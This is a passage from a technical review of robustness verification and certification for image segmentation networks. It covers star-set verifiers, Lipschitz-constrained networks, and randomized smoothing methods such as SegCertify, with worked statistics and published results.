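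VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which teams submit verification tools and the organisers run them on cloud computers of equal cost. Each benchmark consists of networks, input sets, properties to prove and a time limit. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a segmentation benchmark proposed by Yonggang Luo and Jinyan Ma of the carmaker Changan. It uses photographs of cars from the Carvana dataset, at only 31 by 47 pixels, and two simplified U-Nets. A U-Net shrinks the image in its first half, enlarges it in its second half, and copies early layers' outputs to later layers to preserve fine detail.

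The Carvana networks are much simpler. One has four convolutions, each followed by batch normalisation and a ReLU. The other adds one average-pooling layer and one transposed convolution. They have between 275,000 and 373,000 neurons. Massena and colleagues point out that even the leading verification competitions include only simple segmentation networks with under a million parameters.

Luo and Ma wanted tools to prove that at least 90% of the pixels keep their labels. The competition's file format expresses properties as "and" and "or" combinations of conditions on the outputs, which would require a separate case for every possible set of surviving pixels, so they put the counting inside the network. A fourth input channel carries the mask that the network produced, and the network's single output is the number of pixels that agree with that mask. The property is then one inequality, that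 this output stays above 1,314 out of 1,457.

A proof of this kind covers the joint effect of each perturbation on the whole map, so it avoids the overstatement that comes from counting vulnerable pixels one by one. However, it allows up to 142 pixels to change without identifying which ones, so a perturbation could erase a wing mirror from the map and still satisfy the property.

The perturbation sets are much larger than in the digit benchmark. Each of the 4,371 colour values may change by up to 1/255 or 3/255. Even the smaller bound allows roughly $3^{4371}$ different image files, compared with 32 for five darkened pixels. The images are easy, since Luo and Ma drew the 16 test images from those on which the networks label about 99% of the pixels correctly. A tool has 300 seconds per image.

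Four of the eleven tools in 2022 entered all the benchmarks, including the U-Net one. Three of them, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet, combine some form of bound propagation with branching, while the fourth, CGDTest, only searches for counterexamples. nnenum, which propagates ImageStars, entered four image-classification and control benchmarks but not the U-Net one.

### Kidneys in three dimensions

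In *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars* (2025), Stuart and Duggirala applied star sets to a three-dimensional U-Net that marks kidneys in medical scans. A TensorStar is an ImageStar whose centre and generators are three-dimensional arrays. They trained the network on 30 cases and reduced the scans from the usual 128 voxels per side to 32, which leaves 32,768 voxels to label. They also removed the pooling layers. The network has about 460,000 ReLUs.

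U-Nets attach an early layer's output to a later one as extra channels. A verifier that uses stars can keep the same generator weights for both branches, which preserves the connection between them, or give one branch new weights. Suppose both branches carry the value $2 + \alpha$, with $\alpha$ between −2 and 2, and the next convolution subtracts one from the other. With shared weights, the result is exactly 0. With a new weight $\gamma$ on one branch, it is $\alpha - \gamma$, which can be anything from −4 to 4. Stuart and Duggirala use new weights because this lets them drop generators that contain only zeros, which saves computation but makes the reachable set larger.

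They tested three kinds of perturbation. Darkening affects every voxel brighter than a threshold. Beam hardening, a known X-ray artefact, lowers the intensity in the middle of a slice and leaves the edges unchanged. A patch sets a small group of voxels to an intensity between 100 and 102. These are their results for one scan, in which the network marks about 170 voxels as kidney:

| Perturbation | Generators at the start | Generators at the end | Voxels not certified | Time |
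| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darkening, threshold 240, $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 1 | 18 | 1 | 44 min |
| Darkening, threshold 200, $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 4 | 149 | 5 | 57 min |
| Darkening, threshold 200, $\epsilon = 0.015$ | 4 | 450 | 5 | 8 h |
| Darkening, threshold 128, $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 50 | 1,016 | 42 | 35 h |
| Darkening, threshold 128, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | – | – | – | over a week |
| Beam hardening, narrow range | 1 | 821 | 19 | 18 h |
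| Beam hardening, wide range | – | – | – | out of memory |
| Patch of size 3 | 3 | 613 | 29 | 18 h |
| Patch of size 5 | 5 | – | – | over a week |

The darkening results are hard to interpret because the paper describes the attack in two ways. In one sentence, a voxel's intensity is "reduced by a factor of" up to $\epsilon$, which suggests a loss of at most 1.5%. In the worked example, a voxel of intensity 200 ends up between 0 and 1, which is almost black. The second description fits the results better. If zero darkening were allowed, the set of possible scans would contain the original and no voxel could be provably misclassified, but Stuart and Duggirala count up to 41 such voxels. If the second description is right, $\epsilon$ sets how much the blackened voxels may vary, and the attack is severe.

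They summarise the findings by saying that changing under 3% of the voxels alters up to 20% of the kidney. The kidney takes up only about half a percent of the scan, so 20% of it is a few dozen voxels. For a small organ, the share of the organ altered is a more sensible measure than the robustness value, which would still be above 99.8%.

### Which quantity grows

The shortest kidney runs take about 44 minutes on every scan. This looks like the fixed time needed to find the input range of each ReLU, which requires two linear programs per neuron, or some 920,000 in total. Moving the convolutions to a graphics processor and spreading the linear programs over 32 processor cores had already made the runs 7 to 19 times faster.

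The time beyond those 44 minutes comes from undecided ReLUs, each of which adds a generator to the star and enlarges every later linear program. With the threshold at 200, tripling $\epsilon$ leaves the initial four generators unchanged but triples the final number and raises the time from 57 minutes to 8 hours. The longest run that finished, a patch of size 3 on another scan, took 159 hours and ended with 1,118 generators, about one for every 400 ReLUs in the network.

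Verification time depends on more than the number of generators. On the same scan, a beam-hardening run ended with 1,278 generators, more than the patch run, but took only 84 hours.

The wide beam-hardening runs crashed on all three scans, on a machine with 256 GB of memory. Stuart and Duggirala suspect that the cause was the star, which they keep in shared memory, or the linear programs, which grow with it. The runs crashed even though beam hardening has a single free coefficient, which makes the perturbation set only a line segment. The triangle relaxation quickly adds dimensions to that set, while exact splitting would only divide it into shorter segments. Tran and colleagues used exact splitting to analyse VGG16, which has 13.6 million neurons by the competition's count, in about a minute. Their segments were short, so the comparison is rough, but exact analysis might well have finished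 where the approximate method crashed.

Stuart and Duggirala could not compare their tool with α,β-CROWN, whose developers said they had not tested it on three-dimensional inputs. They add that the competition's file format cannot express beam hardening, because one variable has to control many voxels at once. But for a 2022 benchmark on bias fields, another smooth change in brightness, the VeriNet team put the perturbation into an extra first layer of the network, so the verifier received only 16 input parameters and a plain $\ell_\infty$ box. Beam hardening is also linear in its coefficient, so the same construction should work.

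Clinical scans are far larger. At 128 voxels per side, the same network would have 64 times as many ReLUs, about 29 million. Stuart and Duggirala aim for 512 voxels per side and estimate that this requires verification to become at least a thousand times more efficient. The required improvement could be much higher, because the number of voxels would grow by a factor of 4,096 and the linear programs would grow as well.

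### Out of memory

Hashemi and colleagues tried α,β-CROWN and NNV on three networks of a more practical size, and both tools ran out of memory on all three. The machine had 48 GB of GPU memory, 512 GB of RAM and 112 processors. A method based on sampled perturbations ran on all three networks, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

The table gives each network's size and the memory a star would need to represent a full $\ell_\infty$ ball before the first layer, if the verifier stored every generator in full in single precision. The memory figures are calculated from the image sizes.

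| Network | Images | Parameters | Values per image | Star for a full $\ell_\infty$ ball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNet2 | retinal scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 34 GB |
| UNet1 | chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 275 GB |
| BiSeNet | street scenes | 12.5 million | 2,073,600 | 17 TB |

The smallest of these stars would fit in the machine's memory, but a first layer with 64 channels would increase its size from 34 GB to 2.2 TB. Most entries are zero at that stage, because a small filter spreads each input value over only a few neighbours, so a verifier that skips zeros can get further through the network. This saves less memory in deeper layers, where each input value influences more of the layer.

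The number of parameters, which papers usually quote, is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so a larger image adds ReLUs and outputs but no parameters. The 2022 competition included an image classifier with 31.6 million parameters, more than twice as many as UNet1, but only 68,836 ReLUs. It takes images of 32 by 32 pixels and gives one label for each. According to Müller and colleagues, plain bound propagation, without branching, proved that the classifier's labels for 27.5% of the test images were correct and robust to changes of 1/255.

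Bound propagation does not build a star, but it also needs the input range of each ReLU, and a tight range requires a separate backward pass for each neuron. A layer with 64 channels at UNet2's resolution has 5.9 million neurons. Running all those passes at once would take as much memory as the star, while running them in small batches would fit but take much longer. The outputs must also be verified, and even at one second per pixel, a CamVid image would take eight days.

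A large perturbation set can be enough to make a verifier fail. In earlier work, Hashemi and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to imitate the segmentation network and used NNV to compute the small network's reachable set. When they later perturbed many more pixels, or the entire image, NNV ran out of time or memory on the small network too.

The cause can't be determined from a crash alone, and either tool might have got further with different settings, at least when verifying a few pixels at a time. NNV's documentation repeats the result below a longer list of networks, including one with 6.8 million parameters that labels M2NIST images of 64 by 84 pixels. If the result applies to the whole list, image size cannot be the only obstacle.

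### Networks built to be certified

Networks can also be trained to be easier to verify, as the α,β-CROWN team did with image classifiers for the 2022 competition. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, produced classifiers that the team could not verify. Certified training, which trains it on the bounds that a verifier computes, produced classifiers that were easy to verify but not very accurate. The team combined the two, with 95% or 99% of the weight on certified training. One of these networks, for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has 286,820 ReLUs, about as many as the smaller Carvana U-Net has neurons. It classified 53.2% of the images correctly, 39.3% under a strong attack, and 29.9% with a proof of robustness. The description of the Carvana networks doesn't mention such training.

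Massena and colleagues built a segmentation network that can be certified without a verifier. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. Computing the smallest such $L$ is NP-hard, but multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound. For an ordinary network this bound is too large to be useful, since fifty layers with a constant of 2 each give about $10^{15}$. Massena and colleagues keep the product small by constraining each linear layer during training so that its constant is 1.

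The certified $\ell_2$ radius of a pixel then follows from its logits:

$$R = \frac{f^{\text{top1}} - f^{\text{top2}}}{\sqrt{2}\, L}.$$

The $\sqrt 2$ appears because the smallest $\ell_2$ change that closes a gap between two logits lowers one and raises the other by half the gap. In the earlier example, sky leads tree by 0.17. If that network had $L = 1$, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below about 0.12 could change the label.

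Massena and colleagues trained such a version of DeepLabV3, a widely used convolutional segmentation network, on Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. They guarantee that, on average, at least 81.8% of the pixels stay correct under any perturbation within an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1, and at least 77.3% within a radius of 0.17. The calculation takes about 0.1 seconds because it needs only one run of the network and a sort of the pixels by radius. The images have 32 times as many pixels as the kidney scan that took Stuart and Duggirala's machine days to process.

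However, the kidney verifier accepts a network trained without verification in mind, while the Lipschitz certificate works only for a network with the Lipschitz constraint built in. The certificate's radii are also too small to certify anything under $\ell_\infty$ bounds like those in the Carvana benchmark.

The bound is also pessimistic because it assumes that an attacker can push the logits by up to $L\epsilon$ in any direction, although no image could produce many of those changes. Massena and colleagues suggest ruling some of them out by using the fact that each output depends on only part of the image.

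The method also restricts the choice of architecture. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, are not Lipschitz-continuous, so Massena and colleagues left out attention-based segmentation networks.

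## How randomized smoothing certifies every pixel at once

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, and takes a vote on the class of every pixel. If a large enough majority agrees on a pixel, a theorem guarantees that no small perturbation can change the winning class. Each run is an ordinary forward pass, so the method works for networks of any size or architecture that a graphics processor can run.

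Write $f_i(x)$ for the label that the base network, run once on image $x$, gives to pixel $i$. The smoothed network gives the pixel the label that the base network returns most often under noise:

$$g_i(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f_i(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise changes every value in the image independently, with standard deviation $\sigma$. On a scale from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ corresponds to 64 grey levels, so the noise is plainly visible. On a full Cityscapes image, this noise has an $\ell_2$ length of about 627, while the certificates below cover perturbations of length 0.17 to 0.41. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, suggest thinking of the large random change as drowning out the small adversarial one.

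### The radius for one pixel

Suppose the base network labels a pixel "road" on at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, where $p$ is more than half. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed network then labels it road on every image $x + \delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.75) \approx 0.674$, because about 75% of standard normal draws are below 0.674.

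Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The proof has to bound how far this can reduce the share of road labels, using only $p$ as information about the base network. It therefore considers the worst possible base network, which assigns the road label to a share $p$ of the original cloud and to as little as possible of the shifted cloud.

Any noisy image $z$ has a density under each cloud. The ratio of the shifted density to the original one is

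$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^T(z-x) - \tfrac12\|\delta\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst network should say road where this ratio is lowest, which means on the images furthest back against the direction of the shift. These images form a half-space:

$$A = \{z : \delta^T(z-x) \le \sigma\|\delta\|\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\}.$$

Under the original cloud, $\delta^T(z-x)$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma\|\delta\|$, so $A$ contains a share $p$ of it, as required.

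No real network can do worse than this. Let $S$ be the set of images on which the real network says road, and let $t$ be the density ratio on the boundary of $A$. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_{x+\delta}(S \setminus A) \ \ge\ t\,\mathbb{P}_x(S \setminus A)\ \ge\ t\,\mathbb{P}_x(A \setminus S)\ \ge\ \mathbb{P}_{x+\delta}(A \setminus S).$$

The outer two inequalities hold because the ratio is at least $t$ outside $A$ and at most $t$ inside it. The middle one holds because $S$ contains at least as much of the original cloud as $A$ does. Adding the part that $S$ and $A$ have in common shows that $S$ contains at least as much of the shifted cloud as $A$. (This is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of statistical tests.)

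The half-space contains a fraction $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$ of the shifted noise cloud, which is more than one half exactly when $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. A class with more than half of the votes wins, so under this condition the smoothed network still labels the pixel road.

For instance, with $\sigma = 0.25$, a pixel that the network labels road on 90% of the noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.320. A perturbation of length 0.169 can reduce the 90% to 73% at worst, and one of length 0.320 can reduce it to 50%.

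Cohen and colleagues also show that this radius is the best possible if the share is all one knows, since the half-space network itself changes its answer just beyond it. Knowing more can help. Their general formula uses the runner-up class as well:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the share of the top class and $p_B$ an upper bound on the share of every other class. If a pixel is road 60% of the time and no other class exceeds 10%, this gives a radius of 0.192 at $\sigma = 0.25$, three times the 0.063 that comes from the 60% alone. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a different radius from local Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the smoothed output can change near the image.

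Cohen and colleagues mention a later result which implies that $\Phi^{-1}$ of the road share can change by at most $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ when the image changes by $\delta$. So smoothing gives any trained network the kind of limit that Massena and colleagues have to build into every layer of their Lipschitz networks.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem applies only to the smoothed network. The base network, run once on the perturbed image, may give the pixel a different label even when the perturbation is well inside the certified radius. A car therefore has the guarantee only if it uses the vote over noisy copies of the image instead of a single run of the base network.

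Nobody can compute the shares exactly for a neural network, so certification relies on estimates. For image classifiers, Cohen and colleagues run the base network on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on its share. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and its radius. Otherwise it abstains. The second set of copies must be fresh because the class may have won the first vote by luck, and reusing those votes could overestimate its share.

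The result holds with confidence $1-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ set to 0.001. The remaining 0.1% is the risk that an unlucky draw of noise produces a false certificate. This risk applies to each image separately, so certifying a thousand images produces up to one false certificate on average.

Inside the certified radius, an attacker cannot change the top class but can still make the predictor abstain, as Cohen and colleagues point out. A perturbation can lower the top class's share to barely over a half, and a vote with a limited number of copies is then too close to call.

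### Two direct extensions that fail

The theorem applies to any function that returns one label. There are two obvious ways to use it on a whole segmentation map: treat the map as a single class, or certify each pixel separately and keep the smallest radius. Fischer and colleagues reject both, and the theorem shows how badly each would do.

If each possible map is a class, a Cityscapes image has $19^{2097152}$ classes. The theorem applies only if the network outputs the same map, identical at every pixel, on more than half of the noisy copies. If pixels changed label independently, each could change on at most about one copy in three million. In practice, a few hundred border pixels whose labels change with the noise are enough to make every noisy copy produce a different map, so there is no candidate class to test.

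If an image's certified radius is the smallest radius among its pixels, one pixel that the network labels road on 51% of the noisy copies reduces the radius of the entire image to 0.006 at $\sigma = 0.25$, even if every other pixel could have a radius of 0.4. Testing two million pixels simultaneously requires a strict error level, and at that level it takes about 94,000 noisy runs to have an even chance of showing that 51% is more than half. If the test fails, the smoothed network abstains on that pixel and the whole image has no certificate.

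### SegCertify

Fischer and colleagues solve both problems by fixing the radius first. The user chooses a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half, and the thresholded network gives a pixel its top class only if the class's share exceeds $\tau$:

$$g^\tau_i(x) = \begin{cases} c_{A,i} & \text{if } \mathbb{P}\big(f_i(x+\varepsilon) = c_{A,i}\big) > \tau,\\ \oslash & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $c_{A,i}$ is the top class at pixel $i$ and $\oslash$ means that the network abstains. Every pixel that gets a class then has a certified radius of at least $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a threshold of 0.75 gives a radius of 0.169 and a threshold of 0.95 gives 0.411. A wavering pixel now costs only itself. Later work uses the same construction, including *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

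The algorithm that estimates this network from samples is called SegCertify, and it works as follows:

1. Run the base network on $n_0$ noisy copies of the image. For each pixel, take the most frequent class as a guess $\hat c_i$.
2. Run it on $n$ fresh noisy copies, and count how many times $n_i$ each pixel gets its guessed class.
3. For each pixel, compute a p-value, the probability of a count of $n_i$ or more if the true share were exactly $\tau$.
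4. Correct the p-values for the number of pixels, and decide which ones are small enough.
5. Give those pixels their guessed class. Abstain on all the others, and return $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ for the whole image.

Each run of the network on a noisy copy of the image gives a vote at every one of the two million pixels, so certifying the whole map takes no more runs than certifying a single pixel at the same error level.

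The guess can be rough, and Fischer and colleagues use only $n_0 = 10$ in their main experiments. Ten votes almost never give the wrong guess for a pixel that is road on 95% of the copies. A wrong guess does not produce a false certificate, because two classes cannot both have more than half of the votes. The guessed class will have a low count, so the test will fail and the pixel will abstain.

SegCertify tests only whether a share exceeds $\tau$, so every certified pixel gets the same radius, even one that never changed class. It also doesn't use the runner-up's share. The pixel with 60% road and no other class above 10% has a true radius of at least 0.192, more than the 0.169 that a threshold of 0.75 gives, but SegCertify abstains on it.

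#### What happens at the perturbed image

Fischer and colleagues state their theorem for the thresholded network, as $g^\tau_i(x+\delta) = g^\tau_i(x)$ for every pixel where the network does not abstain. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) repeats it in this form. But the proof only shows that the top class stays the same. The thresholded network may still abstain on the perturbed image, and then the equality fails.

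Suppose the network labels a pixel as road on 80% of the noisy copies, with $\tau = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$. A perturbation of length just under 0.169 can reduce that share to about 57%. Road is still the top class, but 57% is below the threshold, so the thresholded network gives the pixel no label. The share is sure to stay above 0.75 everywhere within the radius only if it starts above 91%.

This is less of a problem for wrong labels than it may seem. Suppose a car receives an image that someone may have altered, and SegCertify labels a pixel "road" with radius 0.169. If the original image is within 0.169 of the received one, the smoothed network also labels that pixel "road" on the original. An attacker limited to changes of this size can remove labels but can't swap one for another, unless SegCertify draws unrepresentative noise, which is rare. Whether missing labels are harmless depends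 on how the car handles unlabeled pixels.

### Testing two million pixels

SegCertify is designed to guarantee, with probability $1-\alpha$, that no pixel in the image is falsely certified, so it cannot simply test each pixel at level $\alpha$. Statisticians call the probability of one or more false positives the familywise error rate.

The Bonferroni procedure controls this rate by testing each of $N$ pixels at level $\alpha/N$. The probability that at least one pixel gets a false certificate is no more than the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most $N \times \alpha/N = \alpha$. The bound must hold without independence, and it does, because neighbouring pixels tend to flip together and all pixels depend on the same noisy copies. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the level for each of the 2,097,152 pixels in a full Cityscapes image is $0.001/2097152$, or about $4.8 \times 10^{-10}$.

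The level is tiny, but it takes surprisingly few extra samples to reach it. A pixel that keeps its class on all $n$ copies has a p-value of $\tau^n$, which shrinks exponentially. The number of copies such a pixel needs is therefore

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(N/\alpha)}{-\ln \tau}.$$

| Threshold $\tau$ | Radius at $\sigma = 0.25$ | Copies needed, one pixel | Copies needed, 2,097,152 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
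| 0.75 | 0.169 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.90 | 0.320 | 66 | 204 |
| 0.95 | 0.411 | 135 | 419 |
| 0.99 | 0.582 | 688 | 2,136 |

Certifying two million pixels together takes only about three times as many copies as certifying one. An image with four times as many pixels would need 5 more copies at a threshold of 0.75 and 27 more at 0.95. Increasing the radius adds far more copies than increasing the image size.

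These minimums apply to pixels that never change class. A pixel that occasionally changes class needs more copies. The table below gives the count that a pixel must reach at $\tau = 0.75$ on a full Cityscapes image with the Bonferroni correction, and the chance that a pixel with a true share of 95% reaches it.

| Copies $n$ | Count needed | As a share | Chance for a 95% pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
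| 75 | 75 | 100% | 2% |
| 100 | 98 | 98% | 12% |
| 300 | 268 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 831 | 83% | over 99.9% |

So with 100 copies, a pixel needs 98% agreement to be certified at a nominal threshold of 0.75. The method abstains on many pixels because the sample is too small, even though their true share is well above $\tau$. Using more copies fixes this, but the running time grows proportionally.

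#### The ceiling on the threshold

For $n$ copies, no pixel can pass the test at a threshold above $(\alpha/N)^{1/n}$, because even a unanimous vote would have too large a p-value. On a full Cityscapes image, this limit is 0.807 with 100 copies and 0.931 with 300. At $\sigma = 0.25$, these limits correspond to radii of 0.217 and 0.371.

When Fischer and colleagues plot their results against $\tau$, the curves drop suddenly just after 0.92, and the arithmetic above explains why. At a threshold of 0.92, a pixel may change class on one of the 300 copies and still pass. At 0.93 it may not change at all, and by 0.94 every pixel in the image abstains, however stable it is. The drop therefore depends on the number of samples, and doubling $n$ would move it to about 0.965. Cohen and colleagues report the same kind of drop for classifiers, where certified accuracy declines gradually with the radius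 and then falls abruptly to zero. Even if a classifier gives the same label to all 100,000 noisy copies of an image, that label cannot be certified beyond a radius of about $3.8\sigma$.

#### Holm's correction

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when most pixels are stable. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $\alpha/N$, the next with $\alpha/(N-1)$, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It never certifies fewer pixels than Bonferroni, and Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, explain that it controls the same error rate under any dependence between the tests.

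Holm's gain over Bonferroni depends on how many pixels pass early on. With 100 copies and $\tau = 0.75$, Bonferroni requires a count of 98. Holm also accepts a count of 97 if at least 77% of the pixels reached 98 or more, because the cutoff is then over four times higher. A count of 96 passes only if 97% of the pixels did better. In a street scene where the copies agree almost unanimously on the road, buildings and sky, Holm certifies some of the less certain pixels that Bonferroni rejects. But Holm cannot raise the ceiling on $\tau$, because it tests the smallest p-value against the same $\alpha/N$ as Bonferroni and stops if that test fails.

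#### Allowing a few errors

A user may accept a few false certificates among two million. Lehmann and Romano define the $k$-FWER as the probability of $k$ or more false positives, and show that testing each of the $N$ pixels at level $k\alpha/N$ keeps it at or below $\alpha$. The expected number of false certificates is at most $N \times k\alpha/N = k\alpha$, so by Markov's inequality the probability of $k$ or more is at most $k\alpha/k = \alpha$. Lehmann and Romano also give a Holm-style stepwise version.

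Fischer and colleagues offer this as an option in SegCertify and compare error budgets from zero to 1% of the components, for outputs with 100 to a million components. If the budget is a fixed percentage of the image, $k\alpha/N$ doesn't depend on $N$. If $k$ is 0.1% of the pixels, each test has a level of one in a million at every image size. A pixel that never flips then needs 49 copies at $\tau = 0.75$, compared with 75 without the budget, and 270 at $\tau = 0.95$, compared with 419.

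The gain is modest and may not justify the weaker guarantee. On a Cityscapes image, 0.1% is about 2,100 pixels, and the guarantee doesn't show where they are. They could be scattered along the edges of buildings or cover a distant pedestrian. The second case is plausible because errors at neighbouring pixels tend to occur together.

### Pixels that waver between related classes

Hashemi and colleagues call the abstained pixels a key limitation of the method. Anani and colleagues found that predictions for these pixels often vary between classes with related meanings, such as car and truck or rider and person. Their algorithm, AdaptiveCertify, gives such a pixel a coarser label instead of leaving it unlabeled.

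AdaptiveCertify needs a hierarchy of classes defined in advance, in which, for example, car, truck and bus are all kinds of vehicle. It uses the first $n_0$ noisy copies to average each pixel's score for each class. If the top two scores are far apart, the pixel keeps its fine class, and the closer they are, the coarser the level it gets. AdaptiveCertify then counts votes on the fresh copies at the chosen level. A pixel labeled rider on 55% of the copies and person on 43% fails at $\tau = 0.75$, but it is "human" on 98% and passes easily with 300 copies.

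The guarantee carries over because merging classes only changes the base network's output, and the theorem assumes nothing about the base network. The levels must come from the first batch of copies. If the algorithm chose the level after seeing the counts, it could pick whichever level passed, and the error rate would no longer be $\alpha$. The user loses detail when classes are merged. The label "human" is probably enough for a car that has to brake, but a class that combined road and pavement would not help much.

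### Other kinds of perturbation

Non-Gaussian noise can give certificates for other perturbation sets. For example, Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work that proves an $\ell_1$ guarantee using Laplace noise. SegCertify's tests don't depend on the type of noise, so it can use any smoothing theorem that turns a share above $\tau$ into a set of safe perturbations. Fischer and colleagues describe how to extend it to other norms. They also apply it to three-dimensional point clouds, where each point gets a label such as the part of the object it belongs to, and certify some of these labels against rotations of the object.

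Converting an $\ell_2$ certificate into an $\ell_\infty$ one doesn't work for large images. On a full Cityscapes image, an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 1/255 allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 9.8. To certify that radius with $\tau = 0.95$, SegCertify would need noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 6, which is six times the range from black to white and would leave an image in which no network could recognise anything.

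Larger images help a little in the $\ell_2$ case. Cohen and colleagues point out that they tolerate more noise because nearby pixels are similar, so the noise can be averaged out. Averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. An image with twice the height and width can therefore take about twice the $\sigma$ before its content disappears, and the certified radius also roughly doubles.

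### One perturbation against many pixels

SegCertify counts certified pixels one by one, so it too can overstate the harm that a single perturbation can do. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) try to reduce this overstatement for smoothed networks in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, as Massena and colleagues do for Lipschitz networks.

Under standard smoothing, each pixel's certificate is a ball centred on the original image. The certificates therefore don't rule out that a perturbation of length 0.2, in any direction, simultaneously flips every pixel whose radius is less than 0.2. Considering the pixels together then gives the same answer as counting them one at a time.

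Schuchardt and colleagues therefore divide the image into a grid and use different noise to label the pixels in each cell, adding little noise near the cell and much more far away. This relies on the base network labelling a pixel mostly from its surroundings, as many convolutional networks do. Each resulting certificate has a short radius for nearby changes and a long one for distant changes, so an attacker has to divide a limited total perturbation among the regions.

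A small example shows the effect. Divide an image into a left and a right half and take one pixel from each. For each pixel, use $\sigma = 0.1$ in its own half and $\sigma = 0.4$ in the other half, and suppose both pixels keep their class on 95% of the noisy copies. If $b_L$ and $b_R$ are the squared lengths of the perturbation in the two halves, the left pixel is safe as long as

$$\frac{b_L}{0.1^2} + \frac{b_R}{0.4^2} < \Phi^{-1}(0.95)^2 = 2.71,$$

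and the right pixel is safe under the same condition with the halves swapped. An attacker can break the left certificate with a perturbation of length 0.164 confined to the left half, and likewise for the right pixel. Breaking both certificates with one image takes a total length of 0.226. Against a perturbation of length 0.2, neither pixel has a certificate of its own, but at least one of the two is guaranteed to keep its class.

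For a full image, finding the attacker's best split is a mixed-integer linear program with a yes-or-no variable for each pixel. Schuchardt and colleagues make it manageable by using one noise distribution for all the pixels in a cell and rounding the certificates into a limited number of bins. They also derive a linear relaxation, which is faster to solve and still gives a valid bound. However, each cell needs its own batch of noisy copies, whereas SegCertify certifies a whole map with one batch.

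## What smoothing costs in accuracy, abstentions and time

SegCertify certifies most of the pixels in a full street scene, but its base network must first be trained on noisy images, which lowers its mIoU by about a third. Certifying one image takes over a minute.

### The first results

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on HRNetV2, a convolutional network that keeps a high-resolution version of the image's features from start to finish. They trained it on images with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ and certified 100 images each from Cityscapes and Pascal Context, using 100 noisy copies for the vote and a threshold of 0.75. HRNetV2 can also work on a shrunken image and enlarge its class scores afterwards, so they tried several scales. They always counted the votes on the full 1024 by 2048 map. These are their Cityscapes results at half and full scale:

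| Scale | Network | Radius | Accuracy | mIoU | Abstentions | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | trained normally, run once | – | 0.96 | 0.76 | – | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | trained with noise, run once | – | 0.89 | 0.51 | – | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | smoothed, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 6% | 76 |
| 0.5 | smoothed, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 10% | 76 |
| 1 | trained normally, run once | – | 0.97 | 0.81 | – | 0.52 |
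| 1 | trained with noise, run once | – | 0.91 | 0.57 | – | 0.52 |
| 1 | smoothed, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 11% | 93 |
| 1 | smoothed, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 40% | 92 |

At half scale and a radius of 0.17, the smoothed network's accuracy is 8 points lower than the normal network's, and its mIoU is 22 points lower. Road, buildings and sky fill most of a street scene and are still segmented well, so the loss is mainly in the smaller classes.

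Nearly all of this loss comes from training with noise. The noise-trained network reaches only 0.89 accuracy and 0.51 mIoU when it runs once on a clean image. Smoothing then lowers accuracy by one point and raises mIoU by three.

The mIoU can rise even when the method leaves 6% of the pixels blank, because abstaining on a wrong label helps the score and the wrong labels tend to be the unstable ones. Suppose a class covers 100 pixels, and the network labels 90 of them correctly but also gives the class to 20 pixels elsewhere. The IoU is 90/120, or 0.75. If the smoothed network abstains on the 20 wrong pixels and on 5 of the right ones, the IoU becomes 85/100, or 0.85.

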